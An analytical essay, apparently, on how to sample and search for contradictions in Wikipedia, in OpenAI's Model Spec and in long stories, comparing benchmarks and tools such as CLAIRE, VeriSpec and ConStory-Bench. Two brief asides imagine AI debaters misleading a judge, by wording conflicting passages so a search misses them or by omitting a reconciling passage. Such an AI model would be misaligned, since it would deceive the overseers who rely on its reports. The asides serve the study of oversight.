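About 2.4 billion facts form roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ pairs. If each of the 80 million inconsistent facts conflicts with exactly one other, there are 40 million flawed pairs, and a reviewer would need to draw about 220 billion random pairs for a 95% chance of catching a flawed one. With anchored search, 90 random facts are enough for the same chance, since about 96.7% of facts are consistent and 0.967⁹⁰ is about 0.05.

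The number of comparisons falls because the index lets CLAIRE skip almost all of them. In ten steps of 15 passages, CLAIRE reads at most 150 passages per fact, or 13,500 for 90 facts. Without the index, drawing facts instead of pairs wouldn't help, because comparing each of the 90 facts with all 2.4 billion others would again take about 220 billion comparisons.

Anchored search is also much more likely to find any one contradiction. If we sample a fraction f of the units, joint reading catches a given flawed pair with probability about f². If the search is perfect, only one of the two units has to be in the sample, so the probability is 1 − (1 − f)², or about 2f for small samples. With a tenth of the units sampled, anchored search then catches 19% of flawed pairs, and joint reading catches about 1%.

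The difference between joint reading and anchored search is largest when many flaws share a unit, as when one chapter's wrong birth year contradicts 100 other chapters. Joint reading can find these contradictions only if the sample includes that one chapter, but an anchored search can start from any of the 101. In a work of 10,000 chapters, about 300 random draws give a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them.

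The 3.3% is the share of facts that are in at least one contradiction, not the share that are wrong. The birth-year example has 101 inconsistent facts and 100 contradictory pairs but only one error. An error that every article repeats causes no inconsistency. The 80 million inconsistent facts could therefore come from far fewer than 80 million errors, and Wikipedia could have many errors that this method cannot find.

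To count contradictory pairs instead, a reviewer would have to record how many other facts conflict with each sampled fact. If fact i conflicts with kᵢ others, the estimated number of pairs is

(N/n) × Σ kᵢ/2,

where N is the number of facts in Wikipedia and n is the number sampled. The division by two is necessary because a search can find each pair from either side, just as each false link between inventors touched two clusters. This estimate requires the search to find every conflict, whereas the 3.3% figure requires only one per inconsistent fact.

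### Search recall replaces sample size as the weak point

Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE may miss contradictions. CLAIRE is also instructed to search only outside the article that the fact came from, so the estimate leaves out most contradictions within a single article. Calling it a lower bound assumes that the people who confirmed the 23 cases were right.

If the search finds a share R of the inconsistent facts, the observed rate is R times the true rate. The true rate would be about 6.6% if R were 50%, and about 13% if R were 25%. A sample of 70,000 facts would reduce the margin of error from 1.7 points to 0.17, but R would still be unknown. The published range accounts only for sampling error, so the true share of inconsistent facts could be higher than its upper end of 5.0%.

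The same problem affects a judge who finds nothing. If a search from each of 299 random facts finds no conflict, this supports only the claim that fewer than 1% of the facts have a contradiction that this search would find. In a debate, a defender that wrote the artifact might be able to word two conflicting passages so differently that a search for similar passages would miss the conflict.

One way to measure recall is to plant contradictions and count how many the search finds. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 20 contradictions in each of 16 collections of software documentation. With 320 short passages per collection, a single agent running the language model Claude-5-Sonnet found 10.6% of the contradictions, and eight agents that shared notes found 57.5%. Having no starting fact made their task harder than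 CLAIRE's, but their collections were much smaller than Wikipedia.

Another check would be to take the contradicting fact from each confirmed contradiction and have CLAIRE search for the original. If it often failed, its recall would have to be poor. Success would be less informative, because the test would include only contradictions that CLAIRE had already found.

### What the WikiCollide benchmark measures

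Semnani and colleagues also built WikiCollide, a set of 955 Wikipedia facts for testing software that detects inconsistencies. They extracted 89,300 facts from passages in about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia editors consider especially important. A simple search-and-judge program then discarded every fact for which it found no contradictory evidence, leaving 1,880. Annotators removed facts that misrepresented their source paragraphs and judged 331 of the remaining 955 (34.7%) inconsistent.

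The 34.7% is high because the program selected suspicious facts, and Bayer warns that the set is not representative of Wikipedia. At a rate of 3.3%, the original 89,300 facts would include about 2,900 inconsistent ones, more than the total number of facts the program kept. The articles may be more consistent than average because editors watch them closely, but the program probably still missed many contradictions among the facts it discarded.

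On the test half of WikiCollide, CLAIRE achieved an AUROC of 75.1%, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen inconsistent fact above a randomly chosen consistent one about 75% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a simpler program that searched once and judged all the evidence together reached 73.0%. CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the facts correctly, while calling every fact consistent would have been correct for 59.0%.

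These scores mostly reflect how well the systems judge evidence. One program had already flagged every fact in WikiCollide as suspicious, so the consistent facts are unusually hard to tell from the inconsistent ones. The benchmark also lacks any contradiction that the first search missed. Retrieving more passages improved CLAIRE's results only slightly on this benchmark, but it could help more with contradictions that are hard to find. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and newer ones may judge the evidence better.

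### Help for human editors

CLAIRE was more clearly useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with a browser extension based on CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article without it, using search engines and chatbots if they wished. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the extension, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident.

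The sample was only eight people, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. But the result fits what the editors said about the work. Without the tool, one found it hard to locate articles with overlapping information. Another complained about how often the tool was wrong, which would be a bigger nuisance in an ordinary article with fewer real inconsistencies.

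Bayer noted in December 2025 that the extension did not seem to be publicly available. Stanford's *Help Improve Wikipedia*, an undated project website, invites volunteers to review possible inconsistencies that a language model has flagged. The research team then submits corrections to Wikipedia.

### Searching for disagreement instead of similarity

CLAIRE's index finds passages similar in meaning to a given fact, and a passage that agrees with the fact may be as similar to it as one that contradicts it. If 100 articles give a person's correct birth year and one gives the wrong year, a search that starts from a correct article may return 15 passages that all agree with it.

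*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with about 63,000 pairs of passages, each an original and an edited version that contradicted it. Search programs that compare embeddings were close to chance at telling the two apart. BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, did substantially better.

*Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, proposes a separate search for contradictory evidence. The search uses BM25 to collect 1,000 candidates, compared with 100 for supporting evidence, and a language model then checks them for contradictions. BM25's word matching helps because medical contradictions often contain phrases such as "no evidence of". It would probably help less with Wikipedia, because 54.7% of the inconsistencies in WikiCollide are numerical, and an error such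 as a wrong year has no such phrase to search for.

A database lets a checker look up the conflicting value directly. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) compares Wikipedia tables with Wikidata, a database that stores facts as properties of people, places and other things. Its system, Kontrast, takes a question with a known answer from a Wikipedia table, translates it into a Wikidata query and compares the two answers. For the elevation of Dakar, the table gives 22 metres and Wikidata gives 10, possibly because they refer to different points in the city.

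A lookup can also fail in ways that look like a contradiction. The table listed Justin Gatlin as the fastest runner in the first semi-final of the men's 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics, but the query returned Usain Bolt because Wikidata did not distinguish between the semi-finals. The method works only for facts that someone has entered in a database, so it can't check most of what a novel or a plan contains.

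## Conflicting rules in the OpenAI Model Spec: grouping rules before comparing them

CLAIRE can skip almost all comparisons because two passages about the same fact usually have similar meanings, but rules can conflict without being similar. OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how the company wants its models to behave, has one rule about editing text and another about writing code. These rules seem unrelated, but they can conflict when a user asks for an edit to code that doesn't work.

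*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's post on how it writes the document, lists consistency between the rules as a goal. OpenAI's published tests, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), use 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses of the Spec, but each prompt is written to test a single clause. Such a test can show that a model breaks a rule, but it isn't designed to find two rules that no model could follow at once.

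Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for conflicting rules in the 18 August 2026 edition of the OpenAI Model Spec. Their system, VeriSpec, sorts the rules into groups and has a language model look for conflicts within each group. The sampling unit is therefore a group of related rules, and VeriSpec inspects every group rather than a random sample.

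### When two rules are inconsistent

In VeriSpec, each rule has a precondition P, which describes when it applies, and a postcondition Q, which describes what the model must then do. Each rule also has an authority level A, which from highest to lowest can be root, system, developer, user or guideline. If two rules at different levels conflict, the higher one takes precedence, so only conflicts between rules at the same level are unresolved.

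Two rules i and j are inconsistent if they have the same authority and there is a feasible situation s in which both apply but no behaviour satisfies both:

Aᵢ = Aⱼ and ∃s: Pᵢ(s, C) ∧ Pⱼ(s, C) ∧ UNSAT(Qᵢ(s, C), Qⱼ(s, C)).

C is the combined context of the two rules, meaning the examples, exceptions and other passages that affect how to read them.

The code example comes from the user level. Under one rule, a model asked to transform a text should leave alone whatever the user didn't ask to change. Under another, code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors. Suppose a user pastes a function with a missing bracket, asks for explanatory comments in the code, and wants only the code back. Adding the bracket changes something the user didn't ask to change, but leaving it out means returning code that won't run.

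A reader comparing these two Model Spec rules has to think of a situation where they conflict, whereas the two Wikipedia passages about Lúcio Costa's age conflict as written. This makes each comparison harder, and it means that a search for similar passages may never pair the two rules.

### The number of pairs

Xie and colleagues extracted 405 rules, which form 81,810 pairs, and eventually confirmed five conflicts. If these were the only flawed pairs, a reviewer would have to draw about 37,000 different pairs at random for a 95% chance of including at least one. That is 45% of all pairs, which leaves a chance of about 0.55⁵, or 5%, of missing all five.

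Ignoring pairs of rules at different authority levels reduces the number of pairs to 27,589, since the root level has 190 rules, the guideline level 108, the user level 87, the system level 15 and the developer level 5. The reviewer would still need about 12,400 of them. Each request VeriSpec makes to its language model covers a whole group of rules and costs about 35 cents. Even if a request about a single pair cost a tenth of that, five passes over the 27,589 pairs would cost about $4,800, compared with $56 for VeriSpec.

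Researchers who use language models to analyse software requirements group them for similar reasons. *ARLO* (2025) describes a tool that derives a software architecture from written requirements, and clusters the requirements to avoid a model call for every pair. *Enhancing User-Feedback Driven Requirements Prioritization* (2026) groups requirements because reading many unrelated ones at once can confuse a model, even if they all fit in its input.

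### How VeriSpec forms its groups

OpenAI had already put 279 short tags in the text, mostly to mark individual rules. Xie and colleagues used Claude Code, a coding agent, to tag 126 statements that OpenAI had left unmarked. They counted any statement that tells the model how to behave in some situation, including permissions such as "the assistant may refuse".

Language models then proposed topics, such as the length of answers or the handling of confidential information, and wrote a yes-or-no test for whether a rule belongs to each. After splitting the largest topics, the researchers had 45. A rule can belong to several topics, and 162 rules do. As a check, the researchers hid the document's cross-references from the models. Rules that refer to each other shared a topic about seven times as often as random pairs.

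VeriSpec links rules at the same authority level in two ways. A semantic link joins rules that share a topic, wherever they are in the document. A syntactic link joins rules that are in the same subsection, share a worked example or refer to each other. The resulting graph has 2,903 semantic and 5,345 syntactic links.

Sorting the rules by authority level and topic produced 113 groups, many with only one or two rules. VeriSpec merged each small group with the group at the same level that shared the most rules and links with it, as long as the result stayed below a size limit. This left 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules, with a median of 16.

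The code example depended on this merging. The rule about leaving text unchanged has the topic "transformation fidelity", and the rule about working code has the topic "output format adherence". Grouping by topic alone would have left the two rules in separate groups.

### Why a pair needs its context

Two rules can seem to conflict when they are read without a third passage that reconciles them. Under the Model Spec, the model should be warm and should not lie, which seems impossible when a friendly answer would be untrue. OpenAI points out that the section on lying covers this case by specifying that the model should be polite but not tell white lies. A reviewer who saw only the two rules would report a conflict that the document already resolves. In a debate, a challenger could mislead a judge by citing two such rules and omitting the passage that reconciles them.

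VeriSpec therefore gives its language model, Claude Opus 5, each group's rules along with the relevant examples, exceptions and definitions. To report a conflict, the model must describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and show that the context doesn't resolve the problem.

Context can also make a conflict harder to judge. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes an example in which a developer wants type labels added to a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug that makes it return zero for any list of positive numbers. According to the example, the model should leave the bug alone if a program will use the output, and point it out if the model is chatting with a person. The function runs despite the bug, so the example doesn't cover code that fails to run because of a missing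 bracket, though one could argue that it calls for the same treatment. Xie and colleagues regard the conflict as unresolved because the edition they studied doesn't specify which rule takes precedence.

Confirming a conflict thus requires showing that no passage settles it. Like finding the missing step for booking a venue, this can in principle require reading the whole document. VeriSpec's language model sees only the context attached to the rules in its group, so it may report a conflict that a distant passage resolves. A single sentence can settle many conflicts. For example, the October 2025 edition requires models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict, which may help explain why none of VeriSpec's root-level reports survived human review.

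### What each method found

The researchers compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods. Every method used Claude Opus 5 and had five attempts. Two people independently reviewed each candidate and discussed their disagreements.

| What the model received | Candidates | Confirmed | Total cost | Cost per confirmed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, as a coding agent | 9 | 0 | $27.66 | – |
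| Whole text, in one prompt | 16 | 0 | $4.92 | – |
| Text of one section at a time | 10 | 1 | $58.64 | $58.64 |
| Rules grouped by section | 8 | 1 | $63.94 | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, without the required proof | 221 | 3 | $47.46 | $15.82 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $55.62 | $11.12 |

Reading the whole text gives a model access to every pair, but neither whole-text method found a conflict that the reviewers accepted. The models often identified a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception. One false report was that the permission to transform a user's text conflicted with the bans on certain content, although the passage on transformations explicitly covers that case.

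The whole-text prompt was also by far the cheapest method, at about a dollar per attempt. Xie and colleagues gave all methods the same number of attempts, not the same budget. For the price of VeriSpec, they could have run the whole-text prompt about 56 times. The prompt doesn't look promising, since it produced 16 false reports and no true ones, but the experiment can't rule out that it would have found a real conflict with many more attempts.

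Grouping by section found only one conflict, between two rules in the same section. It missed the code example because those rules are in different sections. These sections were next to each other in the October 2025 edition, so whether a boundary separates two rules matters more here than the distance between them. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of the standing instructions for three AI coding tools, also found flaws at boundaries. They tended to occur where subsystems met in instructions written as one long text, and where modules met in modular instructions.

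Requiring a proof reduced the number of candidates from 221 to 13. The cost column understates the benefit because it leaves out the reviewers' time. If both reviewers spent ten minutes on each candidate, 221 candidates would take about 74 hours of their combined time, and 13 would take a little over four. The number of confirmed conflicts rose from three to five when a proof was required, though a difference that small in a single document could easily be due to chance.

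### How firm the five conflicts are

Three of the other four confirmed conflicts are fairly clear:

- The model must obey local law and must also tell users when it omits something for legal reasons. A law could require the omission and forbid mentioning it.
- The model should state clearly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong, but it should also help with creative writing without imposing its own view. A user might ask for a fictional monologue in favour of slavery.
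- The model should point out false premises, but it should transform text without comment when a program will use the output. A developer might want a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand".

The remaining example is weaker. A parent describes conduct that endangers their child and asks the model to say that they are not a bad mother. According to Xie and colleagues, one rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. But the model can satisfy both rules by withholding the reassurance, because a permission doesn't require it to act. The document may well be confusing here, but this pair of rules doesn't seem to meet the definition of an inconsistency.

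The code example is also open to dispute. Under the rule, code should "typically" run, which could allow an exception for broken code that the user supplied. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions, but they did not go as far as agreeing that each is a defect.

### Conflicts between groups

VeriSpec can't find a conflict between two rules that never appear in the same group, and most pairs don't. The 190 root-level rules form 17,955 pairs, but they are spread over 14 groups. No group has more than 26 rules, which form 325 pairs, so the 14 groups contain at most 4,550 pairs. The same calculation for all five levels gives at most 9,865 of the 27,589 pairs. VeriSpec therefore left at least 64% of the pairs that could conflict under its definition uncompared. If every group had the median size of 16 rules, that share would be about 86%.

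Most of these pairs are probably harmless, since the groups bring related rules together. All 15 system-level rules are in one group, so no pair at that level is split. But at the user level, where VeriSpec found four of its five conflicts, the 87 rules are spread over eight groups. A different size limit might have separated the two rules in the code example and might have brought together others that are now apart.

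How the groups are formed matters in other tools too. *DRILS* (2026) describes a tool that predicts which requirements a proposed change will affect, and warns that random batches can separate requirements that depend on each other. The tool instead groups requirements by meaning, and leaves out background knowledge when grouping because it can make different requirements look alike. So information that helps a model judge a pair can be unhelpful for deciding which pairs to judge. *ARLO* acknowledges that its clusters may slightly reduce accuracy, because they rely on a cruder measure of similarity than a language model's judgement.

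A reviewer could check random pairs of rules from different groups for conflicts the grouping missed. But there are at least 17,724 such pairs, so even if a sample of 299 contained no conflicts, there could be more than 170 among the rest.

VeriSpec may also have missed conflicts within its groups. Xie and colleagues report that the number of distinct candidates levelled off at the fifth and final pass. But the five passes produced only 17 reports of 13 candidates, so at least nine candidates were reported just once. The Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see, takes the share of one-off sightings as the chance that the next sighting will be new. Here, the chance that the next report would be a new candidate is at least 9/17, or 53%. At the same rate of reports, a sixth pass would add about two new candidates on average, for about $11. These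 numbers are small, but they give little reason to think the search was complete. Because VeriSpec's recall is unknown, the five conflicts it found can't be treated as an estimate of how many the document contains.

Testing how models behave doesn't depend on VeriSpec's groups, so it could reveal some conflicts that the grouping misses. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated situations in which a model has to choose between two legitimate values. They found that strong disagreement among models often pointed to problems in the written rules, including direct contradictions. But as Xie and colleagues object, models may disagree because of their training. The method would also miss a conflict that all the models resolve in the same way.

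### Checking a document that changes

OpenAI has since replaced the edition that VeriSpec examined. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the document around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi observes that these values often conflict and that the order of authority is essentially unchanged.

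The new edition moves the section on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level. Previously, its rules overrode any user-level rule that conflicted with them. Now they have the same authority, so it may no longer be clear which rule takes priority, even if neither rule's wording has changed. Anchored search suits this kind of edit. The August edition had 87 user-level rules, so a reviewer could compare each moved rule with all of them without relying on groups.

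## Plot holes: how far apart the contradictory passages lie

The passages of a story come in a fixed order, so the distance between any two can be measured. If contradictory passages usually lie close together, a reviewer can compare neighbouring passages and skip most other pairs. But a reviewer who reads only a few consecutive chapters will miss most contradictions if the passages usually lie far apart.

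Two benchmarks help measure how far apart contradictory passages lie. FlawedFictions plants contradictions in old stories by human authors, and ConStory-Bench looks for contradictions in long stories written by language models.

### How FlawedFictions makes a plot hole

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, study continuity errors, which are plot holes where a story contradicts something it has established. If F is the set of statements that are true in the story, a statement φ is a continuity error when the others imply that it is false:

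F \ {φ} ⟹ ¬φ.

The contradiction may depend on several other statements, or on things the story never states. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film investigating his dying words. To notice the problem, a viewer has to realise that nobody could have heard them.

To make a continuity error, a language model divides a story into three acts and lists facts that the first act establishes. The program keeps facts of moderate importance, because negating a trivial fact changes nothing and negating a central one produces nonsense. The model then rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false. Finally, the program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts:

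flawed story = A₁ + A₂(¬φ) + A₃(¬φ).

In one result, refugees walk along a road on a late October afternoon, but a few paragraphs later they are plodding through morning mist under blooming branches. In another, two girls give a traveller a meal and leave, and he never sees them again, yet they are with him when two men carry in a corpse.

A model then checks five times whether the changed lines contradict the first act, and the story passes only if the model finds a contradiction at least four times. At least three people review each story that passes. They accepted about 70% of some 300 stories and rejected the rest, even though a model had confirmed the error in each with the relevant lines marked. The benchmark combines the 207 accepted stories with 207 unaltered ones, and the stories average 731 words.

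### Finding the planted error

FlawedFictions has two tasks. In the easier one, a model classifies a story by whether it contains a continuity error. In the harder one, the model must also identify the sentences that contain the error and the sentences they contradict. It gets credit for a flawed story if it identifies at least one correct sentence from each set, and for an unaltered story if it reports no error. A program that always reports no error therefore scores about 0.5 on both tasks.

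Ahuja and colleagues also made a set of 200 longer stories, averaging 2,703 words. Nine students of English judged 50 of the short stories, and each story received three answers.

| | Short: error or not | Short: error located | Long: error or not | Long: error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Every pair of sentences, read in isolation | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
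| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Students | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |

The program in the second row is a small model that compares every sentence with every other and reports the pair that looks most contradictory. It still does worse at locating errors than a program that never reports any. Two sentences can seem to conflict when read without their context, as rules in the Model Spec can. A story of 40 sentences has 1,560 ordered pairs, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce about 16 false alarms.

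The students and the best model had similar scores but made different mistakes. The students found 64% of the flawed stories, and 84% of their flags were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 83%, but only 73% of its flags were correct. The students mostly overlooked details, while the models miscounted surviving characters or treated a character's bluff as a contradiction.

Scores were much lower on the long stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check located the error in 51% of the short flawed stories and 30% of the long ones, and o1 did so in 32% and 12%. The long stories have 3.7 times as many words and so roughly 14 times as many pairs of sentences. Length may not be the only reason for the lower scores, because the long stories are all fairy tales, unlike the short set. But within the short set, scores also fell slightly with length for 13 of 14 models.

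These models are old, and newer ones may do much better. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which used the yes-or-no task for training, reports that performance started only slightly above chance.

### Plot holes in retellings and summaries

Ahuja and colleagues then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check to look for errors in model-written stories. This method flagged 14% of the original short stories. When models retold those stories in a modern setting, the share flagged ranged from 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings to 53% for GPT-4o-mini's.

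These percentages are not the shares of stories with plot holes. The benchmark counts the originals as free of errors, so the 14% are probably mostly false alarms, and the detector finds only 63% of planted errors. If it performed equally well on the retellings, a flag rate of 27% would imply a true rate of

(0.27 − 0.14) / (0.63 − 0.14) ≈ 27%,

and a flag rate of 53% would imply about 80%. But the detector may raise more false alarms about a fairy tale in a modern setting, so these figures are rough.

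Summaries also had more errors than their originals. The detector flagged 31% of 200 fairy tales and at least 45% of the summaries that each model wrote. In one tale, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the brothers, so the dragon chases the prince when the dragon should still be asleep. The sleep and the chase were consistent in the original, and they conflict in the summary only because it omits the waking.

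### ConStory-Bench

Every contradiction in FlawedFictions is between the first act and a later one, because the program inserts the errors that way. The dataset therefore can't be used to measure how far apart contradictions lie when nobody plants them. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ConStory-Bench, which measures that distance directly.

The benchmark has 2,000 prompts, most of them for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A program, ConStory-Checker, checks the resulting stories for errors in five categories: timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building and setting, facts and details, and narrative and style. The categories include 19 subtypes, such as conflicting dates or a change in a character's eye colour.

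For each category, the language model o4-mini first extracts passages that are likely to be part of a contradiction. It then compares these passages in pairs and records the quotations and reasoning for each contradiction. In a story of 600 sentences, for example, extracting 40 would reduce the number of pairs from about 180,000 to 780. But the model misses a contradiction unless it extracts both passages. The published prompts ask for each passage and its conflicting passage in the same answer, so the model may not work through the pairs one by one.

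Li and colleagues report errors per 10,000 words. GPT-5-Reasoning had the lowest density, at 0.113, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520 and GPT-4o had 0.711. But GPT-4o and GPT-5-Reasoning both averaged 0.09 errors per story, because GPT-4o's stories averaged only 1,241 words and GPT-5-Reasoning's averaged 9,050. *ConWriter* (2026) advises reading error density together with story length, since a model that stops early can look more consistent than it is.

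The density also leaves out repeated errors of the same subtype. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, point out that the benchmark's released code counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur at least once. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes the measure in the same way. Ten characters changing eye colour in a story would count as one error.

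### How many errors the checker finds

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a language model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors in total, 200 in each of five categories. The checker found 550 of the errors (recall), and 88.4% of its reports were correct (precision). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.678. The checker was weakest on narrative and style, where it found 35% of the errors.

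Two professional web novelists read the same stories and did far worse. Their F1 score was 0.281 and their recall 17.1% according to the paper's text, but the averages in its table are 0.229 and 13.9%. Both sets of figures are weak evidence of what careful readers can do, because the novelists received one dollar per story and finished all 200 stories in two days. The students in the FlawedFictions study matched the best model, and they received five dollars for a task that should take about 15 minutes, plus a bonus for accuracy.

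If the checker had the same recall and precision on ordinary stories, the true number of errors would be about 1.6 times the reported number (0.884/0.550). This estimate is uncertain because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Two of the paper's examples of successful detection are also doubtful. In one, a narrator says he began hitchhiking a decade before the millennium and later says he has done it for about six years. The checker takes the first statement to mean that he has hitchhiked for ten years, but both statements are true if the story takes place around 1996. In the other, a narrator lives beneath a ruined opera house and describes a night when it was full of people, which could be a memory.

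### Newer models and stricter judges

*MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 38 of the prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Without a special writing system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 0.520 errors per 10,000 words, Claude Opus 4.7 made 0.199, GPT-5.4 made 0.193 and GPT-5.5 made 0.067. If each story were 10,000 words long, GPT-5.5 would have made two or three errors in all 38 stories, so the differences between the best models could be due to chance.

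Wan and Chen got much higher densities with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna, writing about 10,000 words in one go, had a density of 5.4 when they counted subtypes and 8.0 when they counted every reported contradiction. The first figure is about 80 times the density Ma and colleagues found for GPT-5.5. The writing models and prompts differ, but a gap this large suggests that the judges have very different standards. ConStory-Bench densities are therefore much more useful for comparing models under the same judge than for estimating how many contradictions a story contains.

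### Growth with length

The number of random pairs of passages needed to catch a contradiction depends on whether the number of contradictions grows in proportion to a story's length or to its number of pairs. Li and colleagues found roughly linear growth with length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But most of these stories had fewer than 10,000 words, and a correlation can be high even if growth accelerates.

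Stories of up to 100,000 words give a better test, although judges overlook more in them. When a judge was asked to list every contradiction in stories by an early version of Wan and Chen's writing system, the number listed per word fell by roughly 40% from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and again from 50,000 to 100,000. Wan and Chen attribute this to judges missing contradictions in long texts. They therefore had the judge report only contradictions whose later passage is in the last 10,000 words or so, while checking those words against everything before them.

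This measure separates the two kinds of growth well. In a story of 10,000 words, the last 10,000 words are the whole story. In a story of 100,000 words, the last 10,000 words form 19 times as many pairs of passages, because each passage also pairs with those in the preceding 90,000 words. If every pair were equally likely to conflict, the density would be 19 times as high.

The actual increase was far smaller. Wan and Chen tested a simple method in which the model writes each chapter from an outline and a running summary. From 10,000 to 100,000 words, the density rose from 9.2 to 11.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 6.7 to 9.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna. With their own system, which also keeps a structured record of the story so far, it rose by 13% and 6%. The judge might miss conflicts with distant chapters, although it showed no such loss for explicit contradictions in a test with planted errors.

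Contradictions in these stories thus grow only slightly faster than length. Suppose a novel of 100,000 words has 90 contradictions, about nine per 10,000 words, and we divide it into 1,000 passages of 100 words. A reviewer who checks random pairs of passages needs about 17,000 pairs for a 95% chance of catching a contradiction. A reviewer who compares every passage in a random sample with all the others in the sample needs about 180 passages for the same chance.

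### Choosing pairs by distance

For seven subtypes, Li and colleagues report the average position of the passage that establishes a fact, the average position of the passage that contradicts it, and the average gap between them, all as percentages of the story's length. The average gap is often larger than the difference between the two average positions, which means the contradicting passage sometimes comes first. The table therefore shows the average positions of the earlier and later passages, calculated from the published figures. The last row gives the values for two positions chosen at random.

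| | Earlier passage | Later passage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographical contradictions | 14% | 45% | 31.0% |
| Conflicting dates or seasons | 21% | 51% | 29.7% |
| Memory contradictions | 17% | 43% | 25.4% |
| Conflicting quantities | 20% | 44% | 23.8% |
| Violations of the world's rules | 20% | 43% | 23.4% |
| Confused names | 16% | 40% | 23.3% |
| Perspective confusions | 11% | 15% | 4.7% |
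| Two random positions | 33% | 67% | 33.3% |

Perspective confusions, such as a switch from "he" to "I" mid-scene, usually involve neighbouring passages. Their average gap is 4.7% of the story's length, so at most 47% of them can have a gap of 10% or more. A reviewer who compares only passages less than a tenth of the story apart therefore samples from just 19% of all pairs, and those pairs contain at least 53% of these errors.

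Reading continuous text also works well for perspective confusions. Suppose a reviewer reads one continuous tenth of a story, chosen at random, and treats the end as joined to the beginning so that every passage has the same chance of selection. If the gap g between two passages is less than 0.10 of the story's length, the reviewer sees both with probability 0.10 − g. With an average gap of 0.047, this catches at least 5.3% of these errors, however the individual gaps vary. Reading the same amount in short, scattered passages would catch about 1%.

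For geographical contradictions, the average gap of 31.0% is close to the 33.3% expected for two random positions. If the gaps also vary like those of random pairs, a continuous tenth of the text and a scattered tenth would each catch about 1% of these contradictions, and knowing the distance would hardly help. The averages do not show whether the gaps vary this way. If every gap were instead between 29% and 33%, a reviewer could ignore about 94% of all pairs of passages. That seems unlikely, because the average ranges from 19.4% for one model to 44.5% for another.

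Anchored search is better suited to these distant contradictions, because the distance between the passages doesn't matter if the search covers the whole story. Many geographical contradictions should be easy to search for, since both passages are likely to name the same place. A search for names would miss the contradiction in the refugee example, because "late October afternoon" and "blooming branches" share no name.

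The table also shows that both passages in a contradiction come earlier on average than those of a random pair. This may be a reason for reviewers to concentrate on the first half of a story, although the checker may just notice more there. The ending still needs review, because Wan and Chen found at least as many contradictions per word in the last tenth of their longest stories as in a short story. A reviewer could draw early passages more often, as long as late ones still have a reasonable chance of being selected.

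### Plot lines that go nowhere

Some plot holes are omissions rather than contradictions between two passages. The television series *Game of Thrones* introduces a mysterious woman, Quaithe, whose prophecies never play out, but no other scene conflicts with hers. The flaw is like a plan's missing step for booking a venue.

Ahuja and colleagues exclude unresolved storylines from FlawedFictions. ConStory-Bench includes abandoned plot elements as a subtype, and its checker has to quote a conflicting passage only "if applicable". The benchmark also covers the opposite flaw, in which a character suddenly has a skill or object that no earlier passage explains.

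A random sample of pairs is useless for finding an abandoned plot line, but anchored search can help. A reviewer draws a passage that raises a question and searches the rest of the story for an answer. If the reviewer misses the answer, a sound story seems flawed, whereas missing a contradiction makes a flawed story seem sound.

A writer can avoid this search by keeping a list of open questions while writing, as Wan and Chen's system does, and removing each one when a chapter resolves it. If the list is accurate, any entry left at the end is a separable defect. The system left more plot threads open when Wan and Chen removed its record of the story, which includes this list.

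Li and colleagues note that models that stop early may also leave plot lines unfinished. Checking a sample only for contradictions would not reveal this, and might even make an unfinished story look better than a complete one.

### Contradictions that the author intended

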